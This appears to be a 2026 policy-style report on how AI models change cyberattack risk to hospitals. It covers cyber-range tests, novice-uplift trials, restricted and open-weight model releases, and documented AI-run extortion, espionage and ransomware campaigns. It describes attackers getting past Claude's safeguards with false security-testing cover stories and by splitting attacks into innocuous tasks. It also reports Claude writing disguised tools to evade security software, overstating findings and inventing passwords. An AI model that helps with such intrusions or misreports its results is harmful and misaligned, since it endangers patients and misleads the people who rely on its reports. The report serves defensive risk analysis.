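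A real hospital network would be harder to take over than the ranges in some ways. It has thousands of computers rather than 20, an intruder has to work out which ones matter, and there may be no way through. But more computers also give the intruder more chances to find one with out-of-date software.

Woodward and Rogoyski argued that AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet give them access where basic security is sound. Their first claim still holds, and it means greater risk for hospitals with poorly maintained systems. Zero Energy makes the second claim harder to defend, because its designers had followed much of the usual security advice.

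Better tests would include a defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) sets out a design in which AI defenders change the network while an AI attacks it, so that researchers can compare the attacker's progress with and without them. AISI has said it will add active monitoring and real-time response to its own ranges. Until it publishes those results, the firmest conclusion is that the best models can get through a fairly well-secured network that nobody is monitoring.

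### How much would AI help a novice?

An AI agent's success on its own is different from the uplift it gives a person. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates the two risks but estimates uplift with capture-the-flag puzzles that AI agents solved alone. The puzzles test for skills in the model that a person could use, but they don't show whether a real beginner would manage to use them.

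RAND's randomised trial, described in the first section, did use people, and found little sign that AI tools helped them. RAND researchers then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants, who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, almost never solved the harder puzzles.

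The researchers wrote simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a program hung. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these puzzles. This is plausible, and a good reason not to rely on the earlier trial's reassuring result. But no novices took part in the second test, and a beginner may wait an hour for a hung program to finish when a researcher who uses a command line every day would recognise the problem at once.

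One of RAND's models also used what a different model had left behind on a system in an earlier attack. The researchers warn that agents could similarly exploit partly patched systems or break-ins that nobody has fully dealt with. Some of the times and costs may also have been lower than they would have been on an untouched system.

There is little other evidence about beginners. Schachner compared the results of a single novice using an AI hacking agent with those of 29 earlier competitors on five puzzles. Figures from the training company Hack The Box cover far more people. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* reports that teams using AI solved problems at 3.2 times the rate of other teams, or 1.69 times in a narrower comparison. Strong teams seem to have adopted AI early, so some of the AI teams' lead probably reflects existing skill.

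The most informative recent trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), studied people with some experience of penetration testing, which is breaking into systems with the owner's permission. The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network.

The people with AI found more genuine weaknesses and reached more of the network, although someone without it got the highest individual score. The same AI working alone never gained a foothold on any internal machine, which suggests that human judgement still mattered a lot. But the researchers used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rather than one of the strongest models. A person might add much less to GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed Zero Energy without help.

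No published trial seems to have given beginners a late-2026 agent and asked them to take over a whole network. AISI's runs do not show whether beginners could do this, because its experts supplied the starting access, set up the agent and turned off the safeguards that the public would face. A beginner would have to gain access, set up the agent and get past its safeguards before its skill made any difference.

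Participants with AI in the trial by Yu and colleagues were also much more likely to attack machines outside the area they had permission to test. Criminals can also hit targets they didn't intend to. The attackers who hit the hospital in Düsseldorf apparently meant to extort a university. A beginner who lets an agent attack an office network may not know that a hospital's laboratory depends on it.

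## Who can obtain these models: Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

AISI's testers used the strongest models with their safeguards switched off. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and checks on who may use a model. Whether a criminal can get one of these models without safeguards depends mostly on how the developer releases it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download its parameters, run it and alter it.

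### What Anthropic reported in April

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe roughly a month of testing at Anthropic. They gave the model a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws and wrote a report.

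Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. A flaw's age suggests that it was hard to spot, but is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. One flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had survived 16 years of heavy automated testing, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

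The bigger change was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These were all successful attempts on the same set of flaws, which the latest version of Firefox had already fixed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls them "181 usable attacks", which makes them sound like 181 different ways into a browser.

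Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, other developers who make their models better at coding should expect the same result, even if they don't want it.

Some of Anthropic's engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is closer to real evidence of uplift than most of the tests in the previous section. But engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, and the post does not report how many of them tried and failed.

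### How much others could check

When Anthropic published these claims, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so the company could not safely describe the rest. It instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company already had the document in April, though this would not show how important the finding was.

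The fixes are better evidence that the flaws were real. OpenBSD's developers repaired the 27-year-old flaw, and FFmpeg's repaired three of those the model had found. To check the model's severity ratings, Anthropic hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 reports. Their rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. However, Anthropic was paying them and sent them the flaws that looked most severe, so this agreement may not hold for the thousands they had not reviewed.

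AISI's tests independently confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large advance, though they used puzzles and simulated networks rather than real software. By autumn, the number of flaws that software makers were fixing provided indirect support. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Several companies' models were probably contributing by then, so these fixes cannot all be attributed to Mythos Preview.

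### Who got access

Carlini and colleagues expect models like Claude Mythos Preview to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they worry about the period before then. Because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find and repair many, Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Project Glasswing let selected companies and open-source developers use the model to look for weaknesses in their own software and test their defences.

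Schneier on Security names Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike among the participants. None of these four is a health organization, and it is unclear whether any other participant is.

Hospitals could still benefit indirectly, because most of their desktops run Windows and receive the fix when Microsoft repairs a flaw. The scheme offers much less help with specialist products such as laboratory systems, infusion pumps and refrigeration controllers. A small company that writes software for a few dozen laboratories is unlikely to have been among the 50. Yet a failed laboratory system caused most of the damage in London, and altered refrigeration settings endangered the French plasma.

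The US government further restricted access to Mythos in June by ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using it, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Read literally, such an order would exclude the NHS and the French blood service as well as foreign criminals.

### From finding a flaw to repairing a hospital

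Whoever finds a flaw has to confirm it and report it to the software's maker. The maker writes and tests a fix, and then every user has to install it. Anthropic gives makers up to 135 days (90 plus a possible 45) before it publishes the details. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, 7 April, the full 135 days ended on 20 August.

But the 135 days begin only when Anthropic sends the report, and Anthropic wanted a person to check each serious finding first. If the 198 reviews took about a month, 2,000 would take about ten months at the same pace. Anthropic said it might eventually have to relax this review.

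The most dangerous time for a hospital often starts when a software fix is released, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Even in 2023, an exploit was usually available within a week, either for sale or free. Mythos Preview can write exploits for flaws that are public but not yet widely fixed, so that time is likely to get shorter. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours.

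Few hospitals could do that. A scanner or laboratory analyser can last far longer than its operating system, whose maker may have stopped issuing fixes. If there is a fix, the device's manufacturer usually has to confirm that the machine still works safely with it. Someone then has to restart the machine, which takes it out of use for a while, and an emergency department, unlike an office, has no closed day on which to do this.

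For example, the WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts in England, 34 of which had infected computers. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited about two months earlier.

A flood of newly discovered flaws could therefore make some hospitals less safe for a time, even if defenders made every discovery. Attackers can learn from each fix where to look, and a hospital that is already late installing fixes will fall further behind. It can protect some of its old machines without repairing them by cutting them off from the internet and from most of its own network. For such a hospital, the NCSC's advice to expose fewer systems to the internet probably matters more than its advice to install fixes quickly.

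### Break-ins that need no new flaw

Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand attempts to find flaws in OpenBSD. The attempt that found a 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would succeed, so an attacker would have to budget for the whole search. A stolen log-in typically cost under $100 in 2023, so a criminal could have bought at least 200 for the price of the OpenBSD search.

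A criminal who can get in with a password therefore has little reason to look for a new flaw. The attackers who hit Synnovis may have needed only a login that required no second check. AI agents also seem to use the easiest method available. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four American companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

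This may help explain why, as late as November, officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the rise in fixes. The fixes may also be working, or some of the break-ins may not be known yet.

New flaws matter more when a single flaw gives attackers access to many targets. If hundreds of hospitals use the same remote-access product, $20,000 is a low price for a way into all of them. New flaws also matter for attacks on hospitals that have done the basic security work and require a second proof of identity at every login. Keeping Mythos Preview away from criminals gave both groups of hospitals some protection, but it did very little for a hospital with a forgotten account and a weak password.

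### When laboratories add safeguards

Some AI companies set capability thresholds, meaning levels of skill at which they commit to adding safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before release. "Critical" covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At that level, safeguards must also apply during development.

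Under OpenAI's definitions, Anthropic's results would seem to put Mythos Preview well past "High" and perhaps close to "Critical", but those definitions don't apply to it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed hacking as an ability to investigate but set no fixed threshold for it. The restricted release in April looks more like a judgement about one model than the automatic result of a rule.

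By November, Anthropic had a more settled arrangement for access. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes one underlying model released under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyber-security and biology. Organisations working in cyber-security or biomedical research can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2.

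The split exists because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. A hospital technician who wants to know whether an intruder could reach the blood bank's computer will send requests much like the intruder's. Safeguards that block such requests also block the technician, but allowing them may help an intruder. Checking who is asking avoids this problem, at least for organisations that can pass the check.

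An ordinary hospital might not qualify for access, since treating patients is neither cyber-security nor biomedical research. A large hospital might apply through its security team, but a 25-bed hospital such as Monadnock would more likely have to hire a security company that already had access.

A criminal might get access to Claude Mythos Preview by lying on the application or stealing an approved user's password. But Anthropic runs the model on its own systems, so it can monitor how an account is used and close the account. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, so it can't monitor or cut off people who run the model on their own systems.

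### What the British and American testers found

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment between those dates. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, so its nine failed runs must have averaged about 15 steps. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, had averaged 11.

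K3 was further behind at writing exploits. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model starts with a known flaw and earns credit for each stage it reaches toward a full exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

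For an attacker, the gap is wider than the difference between those percentages. On average, the leading American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none. All of K3's points came from exploits it started but could not finish.

Irregular, a second evaluator, found much the same pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks much better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one set. On a harder set, K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

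The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, as a possible reason for the gap. If the model being copied refuses to write exploits, its output will contain few examples to learn from. Its safeguards would then also limit the new model's ability to write exploits, but only until the developer found other training material.

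### A weaker model that does not refuse

The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. They had disabled the safeguards on the American models, which members of the public cannot do. The scores of 17 and 28.5 therefore compare the models' capabilities, not what a member of the public could get them to do. K3 may well have been the more useful of the two to an attacker without special access.

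With only one complete run in ten, the true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, a criminal who made 22 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI put the cost of a full run with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so at a similar price those 22 attempts would cost roughly $1,000.

Attacks on real networks would be harder, since these may have defenders and no route deliberately left open for the attacker to find. But criminals who collect access to thousands of organisations can tolerate a high failure rate, because they can abandon the networks where the model gets stuck and continue with the rest.

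Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence after the assessment, according to TechInformed. The licence may influence how legitimate companies use the model, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning to extort a hospital.

### How long does restriction delay wider access?

One way to estimate the delay is to match each leading open-weight model with the closed model that did about as well on the same test and compare their dates.

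| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | The Last Ones | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Newer ranges | About 5 months |

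AISI made the GLM-5.2 comparisons. In the US, CAISI reached a similar view of that model's hacking ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Kimi K3 comparison is based on its average of 17 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. After testing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model, AISI concluded that the shorter gap of four to seven months had "broadly held".

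Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos line. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the same dates suggest that a comparable model without effective safeguards became downloadable between four and eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

This estimate is shaky. K3.1 Pro completed one of the newer ranges in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, but ten runs are far too few to show that the models are equal. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The estimate also covers only attacks on simulated networks. K3 was weakest at writing exploits, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of K3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws in real software. The ability to find and exploit such flaws may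 therefore take longer to spread.

The gap also describes the best open-weight model at each date rather than a typical one. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even at release.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that solved AISI's hardest range in every run, came out in November 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. This fits the NCSC's view, quoted by Martin, that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. It could take longer, because K3.1 Pro failed on that range and GPT-6.2 Astra's success seemed to depend on a new skill, which open-weight developers may not reproduce as quickly as they have steadier progress.

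### Is a few months worth having?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that the debate over access to Mythos no longer mattered much because freely available models were catching up. He was right that restriction could not last, but the months of restricted access may still have been useful. Microsoft can find and fix a great many flaws in four months, and the record number of fixes this autumn suggests that software makers used the time.

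Hospitals gain less from the same delay. If a hospital needs a year to patch its scanners, it will still be exposed when an open-weight model arrives after six months. The delay helps the hospital only if someone uses it to speed up patching or to isolate machines that can't be patched.

### The case for open weights

Open-weight models have advantages for defenders, some of which suit hospitals particularly well. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so it can search its network records for signs of an intruder without sending patients' data to an outside company. It can also adapt the model to its own systems. Neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch the model off, which matters more since the June order about Mythos.

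They are also cheaper. AISI estimates that a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small hospital could afford to have DeepSeek's model check its network every night, though that model is weaker.

Defenders have already used open-weight models in one prominent case. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used them to help fend off the July attack by OpenAI's agents, which a later section covers.

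Developers also have commercial reasons to publish their weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to K3 through its own service. The same article warns that users cannot fully examine how such a model was made and that it might send their data elsewhere. A hospital could reduce the risk to its data by running the model on machines with no internet connection, which is sensible for patient records in any case.

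A private copy of an open-weight model appeals to criminals as well as hospitals because no outsider can monitor it or switch it off. Investigators can ask the developer of a closed model what an account was used for. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers may have similar records, but a criminal's private copy leaves none outside the criminal's own machines. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use becomes routine.

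Much of the disagreement is about timing. A developer could keep a model closed while software makers and hospitals fix the flaws it finds, then publish the weights a year later. Defenders would still get nearly all the benefits above, but later and with an older model. A developer that publishes the weights before those fixes are made cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

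## Criminal and espionage campaigns run with AI, 2025 to 2026

Criminals and spies were using commercially available AI models in real attacks well before Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They attacked deliberately, unlike the people whose AI agents caused the break-ins described in the next section. Investigators have described three of these campaigns in enough detail to show which stages AI carried out and which stages people did themselves.

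Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security products, and each kind sees only one side of an attack. Anthropic can read what a customer asked its model to do but sees little of what happened to the victim. A security company such as Bitdefender can examine the victim's computers but has to guess what was running on the attacker's.

### An extortion campaign against 17 organisations

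Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have hit 17 or more organisations in about a month, including health-care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic did not name the victims.

Claude Code worked on every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, and once inside a network it collected passwords and identified the most important servers. When security software blocked one of the criminal's tools, Claude Code wrote disguised versions. It then searched the stolen files, which included patients' records and bank details, for anything worth money.

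Claude Code also used a victim's financial accounts to work out how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note that quoted the victim's figures. Demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 but were occasionally higher, with a deadline of two or three days. In the criminal market that the NCSC and NCA described in 2023, several specialists would have shared this work.

The criminal still directed the campaign. They gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that contained a cover story about authorised security testing, their preferred attack methods and a seven-step checklist for each new network. Anthropic reports that the AI made many decisions itself within those limits, including how to get into a network and which data to take. Anthropic's later *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) adds that the intrusions began through compromised remote-access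 systems and that people remained closely involved throughout.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building new ways to detect this kind of misuse, and shared technical details with other companies. It did not say whether any victim paid.

The criminal never encrypted the victims' systems, so the health-care providers presumably kept their records and laboratories running. The criminal seems to have chosen not to encrypt them. Claude Code wrote a report after breaking into a government financial institution, and Anthropic's published reconstruction of it lists destroying the backups and encrypting the whole network among the criminal's possible next steps. With the same control over a hospital's network, a criminal could have stopped care.

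### How skilled the extortionist was

The instruction file is the best clue to the criminal's ability. It named particular techniques for stealing passwords and moving between machines, which suggests the criminal already knew how to break into networks. A beginner could have copied the file or asked an AI to write it, but experience is the simpler explanation. Anthropic calls the operation "sophisticated" and gives no background on the person behind it.

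According to the same report, people with few technical skills have used AI to develop ransomware, but this refers to a separate case, in which somebody sold ransomware that AI had written. Readers can easily confuse the two cases and wrongly conclude that a novice attacked 17 organisations. The ransomware case is also weaker evidence about the risk to hospitals, because ransomware was already cheap and easy to get.

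The extortion campaign is more worrying because an AI agent did much of the work of moving through unfamiliar networks, at one organisation after another. Criminals had found this stage the hardest to buy. The agent seems to have saved a capable criminal a great deal of time, but we can't tell from this case whether it could have supplied the expertise to somebody who had none.

### A Chinese espionage campaign

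In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the success rate was about one in six or seven.

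The operators built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Checking whether a password works, for example, looks like routine maintenance to anyone who can't see the rest of the attack. The operators also told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. This got them past its safeguards until the amount of activity exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning the affected organisations.

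Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. People chose the targets and had to approve the break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to steal.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. The operator's share of the time was about 4%, below Anthropic's overall figure of 10 to 20%, which presumably includes the work of setting up each attack. Anthropic based the overall figure on the pace and volume of requests, which measure effort. By that measure, a person who spends five minutes deciding whether to attack a government ministry has done very little of the work, even though that decision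 matters most.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They would hinder a beginner more, because a beginner is less able to tell real findings from invented ones.

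The obstacle has probably shrunk since then. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest range in all 12 of its runs, which it could hardly have done if it regularly mistook invented passwords for real ones.

Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale, partly because the operators relied on free, widely available hacking tools. But someone had to write the program that coordinated those tools, and this group was professional and well funded. That program was less of an advantage by the following September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) noted that anyone could download software that did much of the same coordination.

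### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers rightly criticised the November report for including no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. Without these, other companies could not search their logs for the same intruders, and nobody outside Anthropic could check the account. The report also named no victims, and only Anthropic had the full record of what the operators had asked Claude to do.

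Anthropic had mixed incentives in publishing the report. Admitting that spies had used its product for weeks was embarrassing, but the account also made Claude look formidable and ended by urging security teams to use AI for defence. The admission about invented findings makes the report more credible, since a company that only wanted to impress people would probably have left it out.

Anthropic's more recent reporting is easier to check. Its September 2026 report gives technical indicators for several cases. One was a Russian espionage operation that attacked hotel guests over the hotels' Wi-Fi, using a method Microsoft had described in July. Microsoft's report shows that Anthropic was describing real attacks, but it doesn't confirm what AI did in that operation.

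### The 3AM attack on British schools

*3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, Bitdefender, 3 November 2026) reports that an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a UK school and then reached other schools in the same school group. Bitdefender investigated the attack from the victims' side. Apart from the program that encrypts files, the attacker relied mostly on tools that come with Windows, plus a few that anyone can download.

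Bitdefender thinks a person chose the objectives, while an AI agent carried out repetitive steps, read the results and retried whatever had failed (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*).

The main evidence is timing. On 13 September, the attacker made four attempts at the same step.

| Attempt | What changed | Time since the previous attempt |
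|---|---|---|
| 1 | | |
| 2 | Nothing | 41 seconds |
| 3 | One part of the command | 49 seconds |
| 4 | Everything, using a different tool | 47 seconds |

Across nine retries, the commands arrived 40 to 101 seconds apart, however much of the command had changed. A person typing by hand should take much longer to rewrite a whole command than to repeat one. Before this sequence, simpler commands had arrived two to sixteen minutes apart, which is more like the pace of somebody reading the output and deciding what to do next.

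The commands also suggested that a language model had written them. One tried to contact the school's backup software in a way that did not match the manufacturer's manual. Language models often make this kind of mistake because they write plausible commands from memory. The scripts also had numbered revisions and labelled their output, which is tidier than most people's work during an intrusion.

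This is good evidence that a language model wrote many of the commands, but weaker evidence that an agent ran them. A person may have done the work with a chatbot's advice, since forty seconds is long enough to copy an error message into a chatbot and paste back the answer. Baciu acknowledges this possibility, because Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's own machine. Bitdefender also could not tell which model the attacker used, so investigators cannot ask the company behind it to check its records.

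The AI seems to have been most useful in linking the schools' separate networks so that accounts from one would work in another. This requires configuring many small settings in the right order, and one wrong detail makes the link fail. A model can read each error message and keep trying. A hospital group that has grown through mergers may have separate networks that an attacker could link in the same way. Administrators rarely create such links, so a hospital could set up an alert for new ones with little effort.

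### Where the 84% figure comes from

Three campaigns are too few to show how common AI is in ransomware attacks. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, published on 14 October 2026, appears to give the overall rate. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, an annual survey by Semperis, a company that sells protection for login systems.

"Linked" is the broadcaster's word. Semperis says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". In the survey, 40% of respondents had suffered an "AI-based" ransomware attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. These two narrower figures add up to 84%, so the headline figure may be their sum.

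If so, more than half of it concerns AI that belonged to the victims. An intruder who takes over a company's AI assistant to read its files has abused AI, but may not have used AI to break in. The 40% figure would be more relevant to whether AI helps people attack hospitals.

The survey sampled 1,200 IT and security staff whose organisations had all suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families*). CBS gives the 84% figure as a share of attacks in its headline, but as a share of "surveyed victims" in its first sentence. The two shares could be very different, because 69% of the organisations had been hit more than once in a year. For example, if ten organisations suffered three attacks each, and AI played a part in one of the attacks on eight of them, then 80% of the victims would have faced an attack involving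 AI, but only 27% of the attacks (8 out of 30) would have involved it.

Most respondents also had no good way of knowing. Bitdefender's specialists timed the 3AM attacker's commands to the second and still could not tell how the attacker had used AI. An IT manager whose servers have just been encrypted probably has much less evidence, and may assume that a well-written phishing email came from a chatbot.

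Another result is a reason to treat the survey's answers in general with some caution. Semperis reports that 19% of victims experienced a physical intrusion by the attackers. Ransomware criminals often work from another country, so either this finding is very surprising or some respondents interpreted the question loosely.

Proofpoint's *65% of Organizations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026) has a similar weakness. Proofpoint, another security company, surveyed 953 professionals in 12 countries. To judge whether AI made an attack more effective, the respondents would have had to know how the same attack would have gone without AI.

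### The withdrawn paper that said 80%

A similar figure had circulated a year earlier. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) summarises a paper from MIT Sloan researchers that found AI in 80.8% of the 2,811 ransomware cases it examined. It named LockBit, Akira and other well-known groups as prominent users.

*Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that security specialists rejected the claim. Critics also objected that a company, Safe Security, had co-written the paper. MIT Sloan later withdrew it.

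A case count depends on how the researchers decided that a case involved AI, so it isn't necessarily more reliable than a survey. Identifying a group as an AI user doesn't show that AI was used in a particular case, because the group's affiliates carry out the break-ins and may vary from using AI constantly to never using it. The stolen files and ransom note will often look the same either way.

The 80% and 84% figures measure different things, so their similarity does not make either more believable. One was supposed to be a share of examined cases, and the other came from asking victims.

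TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which found that intrusions by people at a keyboard "still dominated" in 2025. This suggests that attacks carried out mostly by AI were still unusual, although most criminals could have used AI for some tasks, such as polishing a phishing email, while typing every command by hand. Bitdefender described the 3AM attack as the first of its kind that it had investigated, which suggests that AI agents were not helping to run most ransomware attacks by late 2026.

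### New attackers or faster ones?

Investigators can't show that AI has produced new attackers unless they know what those people could do before they had it. They rarely know this, because most attackers are anonymous. Anthropic's September 2026 report contains more clues than most. Anthropic argues in it that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but some of its cases support this better than others.

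Several of the cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established group that steals data and demands money for it. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, an affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. These people were already criminals, and AI made them much faster. London's hospitals also lost their blood tests through an attack on a supplier.

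Another group, in the Chinese city of Changsha, included two undergraduates who were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations, some in health care. Its AI system searched for flaws in security products even when nobody was at the keyboard, and one search found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. AI may have let these students do in 2026 what would otherwise have taken them several more years to learn.

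The best candidate for a new kind of attacker is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks in spring 2026. Working alone, the activist took over at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and, in a separate break-in, stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also tampered with one victim's backups to regain access if they were restored. Similar tampering at a hospital could add weeks to an outage.

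Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a minor activist into a serious threat. That may be right, but Anthropic gives no evidence of what the activist could do without AI. The campaign depended on a custom tool for finding exposed keys to AI services, which a complete beginner might not have known to build.

Fraud provides clearer evidence that AI can replace missing skill. Anthropic found that North Korean workers had used false identities to get programming jobs at technology companies, even though they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write a professional message without Claude. However, Claude's safeguards aren't meant to block ordinary programming work, whereas a would-be hacker has to get around them or find a model without any.

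Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised AI agents to work together, rather than by their technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that 67.3% of the accounts, about 560, had used AI to make malicious software or other attack tools.

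These accounts are not a fair sample of attackers, because they include only people who used Claude and got caught. More careful attackers may have avoided both Claude and detection. Organising a team of AI agents also takes skill, though a person can probably learn it faster than hacking.

The wider evidence does not suggest a rush of newcomers. TechCentral.ie reports that ransomware attacks rose by 8% in 2025, to a record high. That is a fairly modest increase for a year in which coding agents became widely available, although police action or better defences could have hidden a larger effect. The study of underground forums in the first section also found that AI mostly helped people who already had skills.

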